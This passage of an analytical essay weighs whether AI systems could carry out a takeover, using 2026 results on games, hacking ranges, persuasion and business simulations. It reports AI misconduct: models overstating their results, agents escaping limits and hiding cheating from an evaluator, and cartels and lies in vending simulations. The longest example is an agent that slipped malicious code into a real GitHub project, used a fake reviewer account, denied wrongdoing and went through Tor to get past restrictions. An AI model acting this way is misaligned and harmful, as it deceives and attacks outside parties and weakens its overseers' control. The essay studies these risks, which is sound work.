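In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI objected that its models normally keep their hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI allowed this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software built around the test is not. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups. The standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2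 at 97.7 per cent, presumably with its reasoning kept.

The gap between the two columns seems to come mostly from memory. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much thinking ARC Prize allowed it. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7 per cent even with the least thinking, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers can't use the software behind the higher score. This criticism is fair when comparing companies, but it matters less for takeover, since an AI acting for itself would use whatever setup worked best.

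ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even in games the models eventually solved. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had not selected these people for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the model learns faster than gifted players.

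It is also uncertain how new the games were to the models. ARC Prize keeps the scored games unpublished, but the format was familiar by September. Anyone could play 25 demonstration games, and people and AI systems had played more than a million games by the time ARC Prize wrote *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to the technical report, earlier ARC tests had become vulnerable as training data came to target them. AI companies could have built thousands of practice games in the same style. If they did, the scores are evidence of what Chollet calls broad rather than extreme generalisation.

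Skill at one kind of puzzle does not always transfer to another. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, a model sees a few before-and-after pictures and must apply the same rule to a new one. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent and 2.6 per cent respectively. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to decide what to try next, which is evidently a different skill from working out a rule from given examples.

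One ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, comes close to having opponents. When researchers let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. An AI evading a search would benefit from doing much the same. But the guards follow fixed rules and don't change their rounds when a player learns to predict them. ARC Prize acknowledges that all its games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

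Each game also has one right goal, which a model can discover by experiment. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he says most of the feedback on the model is negative. An AI pursuing its own aims wouldn't need to understand users, but it would still need to guess what ministers and generals wanted.

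### Card games made to order

Contests with opponents are harder to make unfamiliar to a model, because the best-known ones appear so often in training data. A model that plays poker well may have been trained on hundreds of books about it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program to generate two-player card games. The program chooses a deck, the size of each hand, and a sequence of betting rounds, auctions and chances to look at the opponent's cards. It rejects games that are too long or too unfair, for instance if one seat wins more than 65 per cent of decided deals when both players move at random. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 drafts, from which the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

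In one of these games, the deck has two tens, two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips, and pays 3 chips to take part. Between rounds of betting, players may risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards. If either player has a pair, both secretly choose to press, hold or bluff. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand, and each king subtracts three. No book covers this game, although poker experience should help.

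Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May, and three newer ones joined in September. GPT-6 Astra came top, but its lead over GPT-5.4, which played in the spring, was well within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, finished about three chips a game behind them. The best score therefore hardly changed between spring and autumn, perhaps partly because the strongest models already played many of the card games about as well as anyone can. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 over the same period.

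Strong and weak models differed mainly in planning. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games where the best move depended least on what happens later in the deal, and 5 chips in the third where it depended most. Letting models think more also helped in all four model families tested, though the gain was statistically clear in only one.

A model's rank in these 50 games also predicted its rank in others. The correlation was 0.96 for ten new card games and 0.95 for six games of different kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Rank in the 50 games was still predictive after the researchers controlled for each model's position on a general chatbot leaderboard. The models therefore seem to have a general ability to play unfamiliar games, which they developed without practising these games, and some have much more of this ability than others.

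Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect strategies for 27 of the games. The five leading models they tested broke even against these strategies, and 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions lost it nothing. But a player can break even against perfect play without playing well, as someone who always plays rock does at rock-paper-scissors. Similarly, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer in the same position, although perfect play often calls for a random choice. The researchers estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from this, but they assumed that the model played its other moves perfectly. An opponent with months to study the model, like the program that learned to beat KataGo, might gain more.

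These matches were also much simpler than a struggle for power. Each model received the full rules and a list of legal moves at every turn. A match lasted one deal, the loser gave up a few chips, and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals. No model faced an opponent that had changed tactics after watching it in earlier deals.

### Winning without understanding the opponent

In another experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against simple computer programs, sometimes with a written description of the program's strategy. The description raised the models' winnings by about 0.7 chips a game. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best reply, GPT-5.4 essentially found it when given the description. Without the description, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. The researchers also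 examined nearly 10,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. Planning ahead and reasoning about hidden cards were associated with higher winnings in the games that called for them, but reasoning about the opponent was not.

A single deal gives a player little chance to learn how an opponent plays. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore uses a 50-round game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite result. The simplest of the learning opponents tracks how often the language model picks each place. More advanced ones calculate what such a learner would do, and then what a player who had calculated that would do. Because the opponents are computer programs, the researchers know exactly what each one is predicting at every moment.

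If a player wins a share c of the rounds, its score for a match is

50(2c − 1)

A player who flips a coin to choose each move scores zero on average against any opponent. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, did worse than this against one of the more advanced opponents. It averaged −13 as seeker and −16 as hider, winning about 37 and 34 per cent of its rounds. A much smaller model from the same family lost by less.

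Training helped, but the improvement didn't always carry over to new opponents. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider. Training on examples of good choices raised these scores to +2.3 and −1.2, but the model scored −14.7 when hiding from GPT-5.4. Like KataGo, a model trained by reinforcement learning became very good against one kind of opponent but remained weak against another. It scored +38 as seeker against a program that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, but −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider against GPT-5.4.

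In the most informative test, Xie and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 records of earlier rounds and asked what the opponent believed about the model's next move. Its answers were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent. In a separate set of 54 decisions, replacing its estimate with the opponent's true belief raised the share in which it chose the better place from 67 to 96 per cent. GPT-5.4 was much more reliable at using information about its opponent than at working it out. The samples were small, and the researchers didn't test the models released in the autumn.

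This weakness might matter less to an AI that was good at hacking. If it could read a ministry's email, it would know what officials believed and would not have to infer it from their actions. Officials who suspected this could plant false messages, and the AI would then have to judge what they wanted it to think.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found similar problems in Leduc Hold'em, a tiny version of poker. More than 47 per cent of an ordinary language-model agent's planning steps relied on assumptions that it later reversed. In identical situations, the probability it assigned to the opponent's next move could vary from 10 to 90 per cent. The researchers then gave the agent a near-perfect strategy as a starting point, a running estimate of the opponent's style, and suggestions based on earlier games. This raised its average winnings by 46 per cent in Leduc Hold'em and 128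 per cent in a dice game, over runs of 30 games against opponents with fixed playing styles.

Software around a model can therefore make up for some of its poor judgement of opponents. But Chen and colleagues' method starts with a game a computer has already solved, and nobody has a near-perfect strategy for taking over the world. Adapting also carried a risk. In direct play at Leduc Hold'em, the adapting agent won only 8 per cent of its games against a version that used the near-perfect strategy without trying to read its opponent.

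In a longer contest, an AI would have to learn from its defeats. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. This finding may be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra, which learned ARC-AGI-3's games quickly, came out two months later.

### From small games to larger ones

Developers might try to create strategic skill directly by training a model on small contests, hoping the skill transfers to bigger ones. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each turn, the model writes down what it thinks the opponent is trying to do, what the opponent expects from it, and how the opponent will reply. Training rewards guesses that match the opponent's actual reasoning and moves.

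The researchers trained the model on one simple game at a time and tested it on a harder, related game. The table gives average scores out of 100. In the competitive games, the scores are for the player who moves first. GPT-5-mini, a much more broadly trained model, did not receive this training. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards.

| Game | Qwen3-4B before training | After training | GPT-5-mini |
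|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (trained) | 65 | 91 | 89 |
| Connect Four (new) | 63 | 76 | 97 |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 71 | 94 | 78 |
| Leduc Hold'em (new) | 61 | 70 | 81 |
| Small version of Hanabi (trained) | 58 | 80 | 86 |
| Larger version of Hanabi (new) | 56 | 69 | 73 |

Some of the skill transferred, but in each pair the gain in the new game was only about 40 to 60 per cent of the gain in the practised game. GPT-5-mini lost to the small model at Kuhn poker, which the small model had practised, but beat it in all three new games. Broad training was thus better preparation for these games than practice on a closely related one. GPT-5-mini may have already learned about Connect Four, a famous game, from its training data, but that can't explain Shadarevian and colleagues' results, because their games didn't exist before.

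Small models do rely heavily on what they have read. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on the simplest kind of contest, in which each player picks one option and a table of numbers gives the result. The model was perfect on textbook games with familiar names. The researchers then removed the names and filled the tables with random numbers. With A, p and q as in von Neumann's theorem, Nie and colleagues measured

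max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

This is the total the players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other. It is zero only if both strategies are perfect. The model got close enough to zero in 34 per cent of games with two options per player, 18 per cent with three, and 2 per cent with five, even when the researchers counted the best of its four attempts.

The researchers then trained the model on correct answers to games with two or three options. On games with five options, which it had never seen, its success rate rose from 2 to 61 per cent, again counting the best of four attempts. A player in a real contest wouldn't get four attempts. The model's first attempt succeeded in 33 per cent of games, hardly better than the 28 per cent for a simple rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. With 12 options, it succeeded in only 7 per cent. It still solved 95 per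 cent of three-option games when the researchers added nine plainly inferior options, so the length of the table doesn't explain the failures.

These failures came from a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The leading models in Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament did well in new games that had more steps and hidden cards, so size and broader training seem to have overcome much of the problem. Broad training already transfers considerably to short contests with written rules, so a takeover story may not need to explain separately where an AI would get such skill. There is much less evidence about contests in which an AI must discover the rules while an opponent learns about the AI. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules but has no opponents who adapt, and the card games explain their rules to the players.

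### Inventing a training method

In some takeover stories, the AI must also invent something, as Sable does with its virus and molecular machines. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of invention in which nobody tried to stop the AI. The researchers chose a recent human-devised method for training AI models that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. They asked each model to devise a method that worked as well, and let it spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

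GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. They failed even though they could measure each result on a computer and try again after a bad one. An AI planning a pandemic would have neither advantage. But the models had to match one of the better recent ideas from human researchers, and most human researchers given the same task would probably have failed too.

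Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. An AI that overestimated its own plans in the same way might attack too soon.

Epoch AI's result is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, so it describes AI before the jump in September. Two newer models did better on the same task, but they didn't fully solve it and already knew about the human method. To test whether the newest models can invent such a method, researchers would need one that people have discovered but not yet published.

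## Hacking, persuasion and making money: what measured skill shows

Most steps in the takeover stories require nothing as inventive as a new training method. Sable steals computers, Karnofsky's AIs earn money and recruit allies, and Agent-5 wins over officials. People have written a great deal about hacking, persuasion and making money, so an AI has plenty to learn from. If it were good enough at these familiar skills, it might take over without being much good at handling surprises. Researchers have tested AI on all three skills, but in many of the tests nobody tried to stop it, as people sooner or later would in a takeover.

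### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses short tasks to measure particular hacking skills. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted. They succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tasks were too easy to show how good the models were.

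Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills in one long attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 on the same budget, and the best single run reached 22. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated 7-step attack on an industrial control system, but this version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

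AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the ranges used for these long attacks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. To take invented numbers, suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 2 per cent chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. An attacker that makes no other mistakes would then finish about 52 per cent of the time (0.98³²). With a 10 per cent chance at each step, it would finish only about 3 per cent of the time.

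A harder range followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with strong access controls and no planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building it and that reviewers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, found no complete route to the target. AISI had expected no publicly available model to solve it in 2026.

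Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail occasionally, but 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

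How the models did it is relevant to transfer. AISI gave them only the objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The problem was at least partly novel, because the models couldn't rely on recognising a weakness that a designer had put there. But the network consisted of standard commercial products, which security researchers have written about extensively. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests outside simulations in which the model found previously unreported flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, so it can't have read about those particular flaws.

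Zero Energy therefore shows considerable skill at a new technical problem, but it doesn't show skill against an opponent who adapts. The network had software that automatically blocks suspicious programs, but no human or AI security team was watching it. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

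An attacker may not need to evade the security team if it is fast enough. Haigh thinks defenders could detect attacks like these, but Diario TI reports that he also warned that detection helps only if they react in time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, an attack that began at six in the evening would be over before midnight, and staff who read their alerts each morning would see them too late to stop it. They could still disconnect the network and reset every password that day, so to keep its access, an AI would have to deal with people who knew about it.

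Researchers have published much less about defenders who respond during an attack. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) calls this a critical gap in knowledge about AI agents. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when its automated defender changed a network's settings during the attack. The paper is partly an advertisement, and the range is so wide that the result must depend heavily on the network and the attacker.

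In a more detailed test, *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) had an AI system defend two working networks against seven sequences of attack based on real intrusions. The system coped with intruders who came back after being removed and with several intruders at once. The experiment is better evidence about defenders than about attackers, because the attacks followed set sequences and an AI attacker could change its approach as soon as one stopped working. AISI wrote earlier in the year that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but Zero Energy had no active defender. Outside the ranges, AISI's own security team had to contain an incident in July in which some agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet (AISI, *Incident Report*).

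For ordinary theft, an AI can look for companies without a good security team. Haigh considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own. Sable's theft of money and computing power is therefore believable on the evidence of 2026. But some targets in a takeover have no easy substitute. An AI that needs a particular army's command network, for example, has to deal with whoever guards it.

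Defenders are also getting practice against AI-assisted attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. AISI estimates that models anyone can download are only 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones at hacking, so criminals will probably be using models with roughly Astra's skills during 2027. By the time an AI attacked for its own purposes, many security teams would already have dealt with its methods.

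### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade people could get them to do what it can't do itself. The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to raise that rating, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

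The table shows how far each group of humans raised the rating, compared with an unrelated chat, and how many further points AI added.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

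The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the losing debaters a chance to adapt. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then used about 50 per cent more factual claims than before, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

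Although this showed a rival adapting, the debater and the AI never argued in front of the same person. In a struggle over whether to shut an AI down, people would hear both the AI's case and the case against it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and their accuracy made little difference. Like the models that won card games without understanding their opponents, the AI apparently didn't need exceptional insight into the person it was persuading.

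An opponent could match this kind of advantage by using a similar AI. If the effects of two opposing persuaders added up, an AI would move a listener by a net 4.6 points when arguing against an elite debater, and by nothing when arguing against its equal. Nobody knows whether the effects do add up. But an AI that wins by supplying more facts loses much of its advantage once its opponents can supply as many.

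### Influence that has to last

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

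A fading effect is enough for fraud, because the victim only needs to believe the story until the payment goes through. It is also enough to win a vote held the next day. Holding power requires a more lasting effect, because people have time to change their minds and their leaders have time to respond.

An AI could try to keep its influence over people by talking to them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether that would sustain or strengthen the effect. Repeated contact would also give people more chances to work out what the AI wants and to look for opposing arguments.

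Fading influence is a problem for stories in which an AI quietly shifts public opinion until nobody wants to resist. It matters less in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 doesn't have to change officials' values. Agent-5 influences which evidence reaches them, so an official who wants to protect the country may do what the AI wishes.

Warnings help people resist AI persuasion, though how much probably depends on the subject. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 policy issues on which earlier research had found AI especially persuasive. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people weakened its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label alone did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a short general warning gives people some protection.

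But *Just the Facts* (2026) found no clear benefit from a warning when an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. People who were told the AI's purpose still lowered their belief by 9 points. The best estimate is that the warning reduced the AI's effect by about 2 points, but the true figure could be as high as 6 or zero. The AI did as well when the researchers removed its instruction to persuade and had it only provide relevant facts and counterarguments. A warning about motives may be of little use against a persuader whose facts are good or seem good.

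Warned people are therefore harder to persuade but far from immune. How much this matters depends on how many people an AI needs to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperform standard campaign advertisements, so an AI might swing a close election if only one side used it. To recruit a few dozen helpers, it could approach a million people and ignore everyone who refused. To keep a population from supporting a shutdown after the government had explained why one was necessary, it would have to persuade most people while its opponents kept changing their arguments, which none of these experiments tested.

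### Making money

Earning money is the least hostile of the three activities because customers want something from the seller, though some also want to pay less than they should. For example, Anthropic let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

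Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, better software and a second AI as chief executive. Claudius learned to find suppliers and set sensible prices, and money-losing weeks became rare. The most useful change was making it follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which was unsurprising because they were the same model. This is a small example of the problem with Karnofsky's millions of copies, since a copy doesn't become a better planner when it is put in charge of another.

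Better instructions stopped Claudius from giving so many discounts, but employees tried other tricks. One offered a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance. Both AIs responded enthusiastically until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee got Claudius to announce that a colleague had become the company's chief executive, based on a vote for which there was no evidence. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then found several ways to get items for free.

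The pattern resembles KataGo's, in which a defence against one attack gave little protection against the next. But Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI pursuing its own goals might not have this weakness. The models are also old now. The newest one in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025.

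Later models bargain harder. Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also produces a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model must handle stock, prices, fees, disruptions and suppliers who work against it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, Futurism reported.

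In a version with several competing vending machines, each AI has opponents that respond to its decisions. Andon Labs ran this version with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182. The broken agreement is some evidence against the assumption that AI systems from different companies would cooperate against people.

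Claude Fable 5 was better at getting others to cooperate. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. These tricks are old, but Fable 5 used them on opponents who could bargain back, which is better evidence of strategic skill than the money it made. However, the simulations included no police, journalists or suspicious employees.

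The sums are small, and earning large ones might require different skills. A machine that earns $7,500 a year can't earn much more, because only so many people walk past it. To make a billion dollars a year from this business, an AI would need about 133,000 equally good machines, and a company of that size would have to deal with tax authorities, banks and large competitors. The AI could instead run thousands of unrelated small businesses, none of which would attract much attention. That would take no more commercial skill than running one, but the AI would have to outwit investigators to hide that the businesses had a common owner.

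### Using the skills together

A takeover would also require the AI to combine these skills towards a single goal. *Autonomous Adversary* cites CAIBench, a collection of cybersecurity tests, as evidence that even within hacking, good performance on isolated tasks doesn't reliably predict success in a complete operation. The 2026 range results show that the newest models have largely overcome this problem on networks without a security team. No comparable test combines hacking with persuasion and business.

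The domains also affect one another in ways that separate tests can't measure. Suppose an AI steals from a bank, uses the money to hire people, and has them persuade a minister to adopt its views. The bank's investigators may trace the money to the recruits. The police then question the recruits, and the minister finds out who was behind their advice. Each operation might have worked on its own, but the investigation of the theft exposes the others.

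Suppose an AI attempts three operations, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. If they don't affect one another, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. But if each successful operation has a 50 per cent chance of alerting people, and every later operation is half as likely to succeed once people are alert, the chance that all three succeed falls to 26 per cent, although the AI is just as skilled. To do better, it would have to foresee who would notice each operation and how they would respond, a strategic ability that none of the three scores measures.

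Models can already combine skills to some extent. Fable 5 combined bargaining with deception, and the OpenAI agents that escaped their limits in mid-2026 combined hacking with attempts to hide their cheating from an evaluator. But Claudius had most of the skills a shopkeeper needs and still made mistakes when a task required more than one kind of work. It could negotiate a price but missed the legal problem with the onions. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire people.

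One reply is that scale and speed may make such fine coordination unnecessary. Burglars, dealers in stolen goods and money launderers support one another without a common plan. Thousands of AI copies could likewise steal, earn and recruit wherever it was easy, and pool the results. Many operations would fail or expose others, but the rest might be enough. If the AI also moved fast enough, it could finish before investigators in different countries had shared their findings. On this view, the 51 and 26 per cent in the example matter little, because the AI isn't relying on any one chain of operations.

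The reply is strongest for money, because an AI can save money until it needs it. Access to a network lasts only until somebody finds the intruder or fixes the flaw, and Haigh wants companies to fix flaws within hours. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months. An AI that needed money, access and public support on the same day would therefore have to time its hacking and persuasion, or keep replacing the access and support it lost.

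It might have the capacity to keep replacing it. If each of the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI held one 14-minute conversation after another for eight hours, they could hold about 240 million conversations a day. Finding people willing to talk would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they point out that conversations of this length are difficult to arrange outside a paid study. Platforms can also demand proof of identity or block accounts, and would have good reason to once they realised an AI was running them.

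## An AI agent against a real software maintainer, July 2026

In late July 2026, an AI agent used both hacking and persuasion against people who had never agreed to take part in a test. Nobody had told it to do this. It hid malicious code in a contribution to a public software project, invented people to vouch for it, and changed its story when a stranger objected.

The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected cybersecurity partners. AISI had put it in a cyber range and asked it to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an older one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such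 an instruction.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so the total is a poor guide to how often agents behave like this.

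### A day and a half on GitHub

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts that the agent ruled out one method early on because it would cause real harm. After its other attempts failed, the agent came across a developer whose email domain, by coincidence, also appeared in the range's network records, and it wrongly concluded that the developer was part of the exercise.

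The developer maintained a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The agent submitted what looked like an ordinary bug fix, with malicious code hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the developer.

The agent denied wrongdoing. It replaced the hidden code with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code useful. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer, and tried to trick AI coding assistants into helping.

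Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He ran the code on an isolated system, used Claude to help examine it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the contribution. One Anthropic model had helped a person defeat another Anthropic model. This is similar to what Barak and Edelman expected, which was that people with AI tools could compete with a hostile AI.

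### Adapting with familiar tricks

The agent answered a specific person's objection without following a script, and when that failed, it considered returning under a new name. Soares's argument about obstacles predicts this sort of behaviour from an AI that reliably finishes long tasks. The behaviour is also better evidence of adaptation than success on a cyber range where nobody responds.

But each response was a well-known kind of deception. In 2024 an engineer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used file-compression program. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years making useful contributions, while unfamiliar accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help. Mythos 5's training data probably included many accounts of the case. The GitHub contest therefore belongs in the top right-hand box, for situations that are familiar to the AI but involve opponents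 who adapt. AISI calls the behaviour new because it had never seen an AI do this to real people without prompting.

The agent was also a worse strategist than the XZ attacker, who built trust for years before using it. The agent tried to win acceptance within two days through unknown accounts, and drew more attention to the code by arguing. Its more serious mistake was targeting a project that had nothing to do with the test, so it would have been no closer to the protected data even if the maintainer had accepted everything.

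The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to avoid some of GitHub's restrictions. But the Tor traffic triggered an alert in AISI's security monitoring, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

Even so, AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. Two people stopped the most serious attempt, and one of them had wavered. According to Red Sky Alliance, a security firm, the maintainer could catch the code only because GitHub doesn't run automatic checks on a newcomer's contribution until a maintainer approves them. An agent that approached hundreds of projects would need only one careless maintainer, as long as its failed attempts didn't lead GitHub to its other accounts.

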